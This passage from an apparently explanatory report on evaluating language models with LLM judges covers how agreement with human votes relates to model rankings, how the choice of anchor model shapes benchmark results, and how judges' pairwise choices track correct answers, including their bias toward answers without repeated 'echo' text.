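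Both situations seem to occur in practice. Frick and colleagues tested LLM judges on human votes about 20 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 65.7% of the individual votes, equivalent to a tau of 0.31, but its ranking of the 20 models had a tau of 0.91 with people's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given different instructions, agreed with nearly as many votes (65.3%), but its ranking had a tau of only 0.72. When Sonnet was given the same instructions as Gemini, it agreed with 67.3% of the votes and its ranking had a tau of 0.88.

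A judge's accuracy on responses does not reliably predict how well it will rank models. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked judges by how often they agreed with people about single responses, then by how well they ordered the language models that had written those responses. The two rankings differed substantially.

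They also had 12 judges rank 18 language models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. The best combinations of judge, prompts and scoring method had Spearman correlations above 0.9, and GPT-4o reached 0.96. An openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.93 when it compared responses in pairs. The weakest judge, Llama 2 7B, had a correlation of −0.13 on one of the two sets of prompts.

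These high correlations depend partly on easy comparisons between strong and weak models. Gao and colleagues recomputed tau using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes couldn't separate, and nearly every judge did much worse. For GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when the models' ratings were about 40 points apart, a gap at which people prefer the stronger model in roughly 56% of comparisons. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is usually comparing models about this close, so a correlation of 0.95 over a wide range of models is weak evidence that the judge will pick the better version.

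For a fixed number of judgements, the rankings were more accurate when the researchers used more prompts and compared fewer pairs of responses per prompt. Further comparisons on the same prompt often repeat the same errors, which extra prompts help cancel out.

### The choice of anchor

Many benchmarks save money by comparing every language model with one fixed baseline, or anchor. The choice of anchor matters even if the judge's preferences are never circular, because some anchors are uninformative. If two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt doesn't help decide which of them is better.

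Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much this matters. They used each of 22 language models in turn as the anchor on 750 prompts, with five judges. They also compared every pair of models directly, which took more than 866,000 judgements.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two-thirds of the prompts gave no information about how the others compared. On average, two models received different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

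With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of models and the human ranking was 0.56 with the best anchor and 0.37 with the worst, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 78% and 69% of pairs. Across the five judges, the gap in tau between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. When the researchers compared every pair of models directly, the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18. Although few benchmark designers take any care over the choice of anchor, it therefore deserves as much care as the choice of judge.

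When DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair, its ranking had a tau of 0.50 with people's, lower than with its best anchor. The difference is probably luck, since the best of 22 anchors will tend to look better than it is. Still, comparing every pair doesn't guarantee a ranking closer to people's, because it removes errors that come from the anchor but not those that come from the judge's biases.

All these values are well below the correlations of 0.9 in the previous study. Part of the gap comes from using tau instead of Spearman's correlation, but the models were also different, and strong recent models may be harder to tell apart. Chatbot Arena's users ask many ordinary questions, while this benchmark consists of difficult problems and creative writing.

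An uninformative anchor also increases the number of prompts that a test needs. Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts that distinguish them. Detecting this lead with 80% probability, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 617 such prompts. The test needs about 1,010 prompts in total if 61% of them distinguish the models, and about 1,370 with o3 as the anchor, but the benchmark has only 750.

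Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor of middling ability among the models being tested and publishing how informative it was. A trial with ten prompts was usually enough to identify the worst anchors. With three models or fewer, an anchor saves no work, so the tester should compare every pair. If the only question is whether a new version of a model beats the old one, the old version is the natural anchor.

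### Correct answers

Some of the strongest evidence that pairwise preferences can track correctness comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), though its judges were LLMs, not people. The researchers collected language models' answers to five benchmarks with known solutions, covering subjects from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. A judge saw two answers to a question, without the solution, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The researchers then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking of models with their ranking by accuracy.

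With the small model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Spearman correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it instead marked each answer as correct or incorrect, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. A weak judge can therefore be more useful for comparing answers than for marking them, although one of the four weak judges in the study did better at marking.

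These rankings were somewhat easier to recover than they might be in practice, because the researchers removed models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. They report that this filtering had little effect on the correlations.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. The judge's choices on these pairs alone still produced a ranking similar to the accuracy ranking, with a mean tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. This is partly due to what the researchers call echo, where a model doesn't stop after its final answer but repeats it, or repeats the question as well.

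To check whether echo influenced the judge, Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When o3 was the judge and both answers were equally correct, the first answer won 65% of the time with no added text, 29% when they added it to the first answer, and 81% when they added it to the second. When only one answer was correct, the repeated text had no clear effect.

Echo was more common in wrong answers, so the judge's preference for answers without it happened to favour the more accurate models. But a developer could easily cut off the repeated text automatically, and the model would rise in the ranking without answering any more questions correctly. The study didn't test models optimised to win comparisons, and it covered only questions with known answers.

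It also can't show that people's preferences would produce the same ranking. The judges had to choose the answer more likely to be correct, whereas volunteers on Chatbot Arena choose the response they like better, often without knowing the correct answer. Judges and people may also choose differently when they answer the same question. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges and typed decision models graded responses using the same criteria. On criteria with an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, the two agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to an LLM judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the two made most of their errors on the same cases.

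Judges, like the reward models described earlier, can therefore agree because they make the same errors. If correct answers exist, the tester should check a sample of the judges' choices against them. If the outcome is a later effect of the response, like the learning gains in the study of teaching, the tester has to measure it directly.
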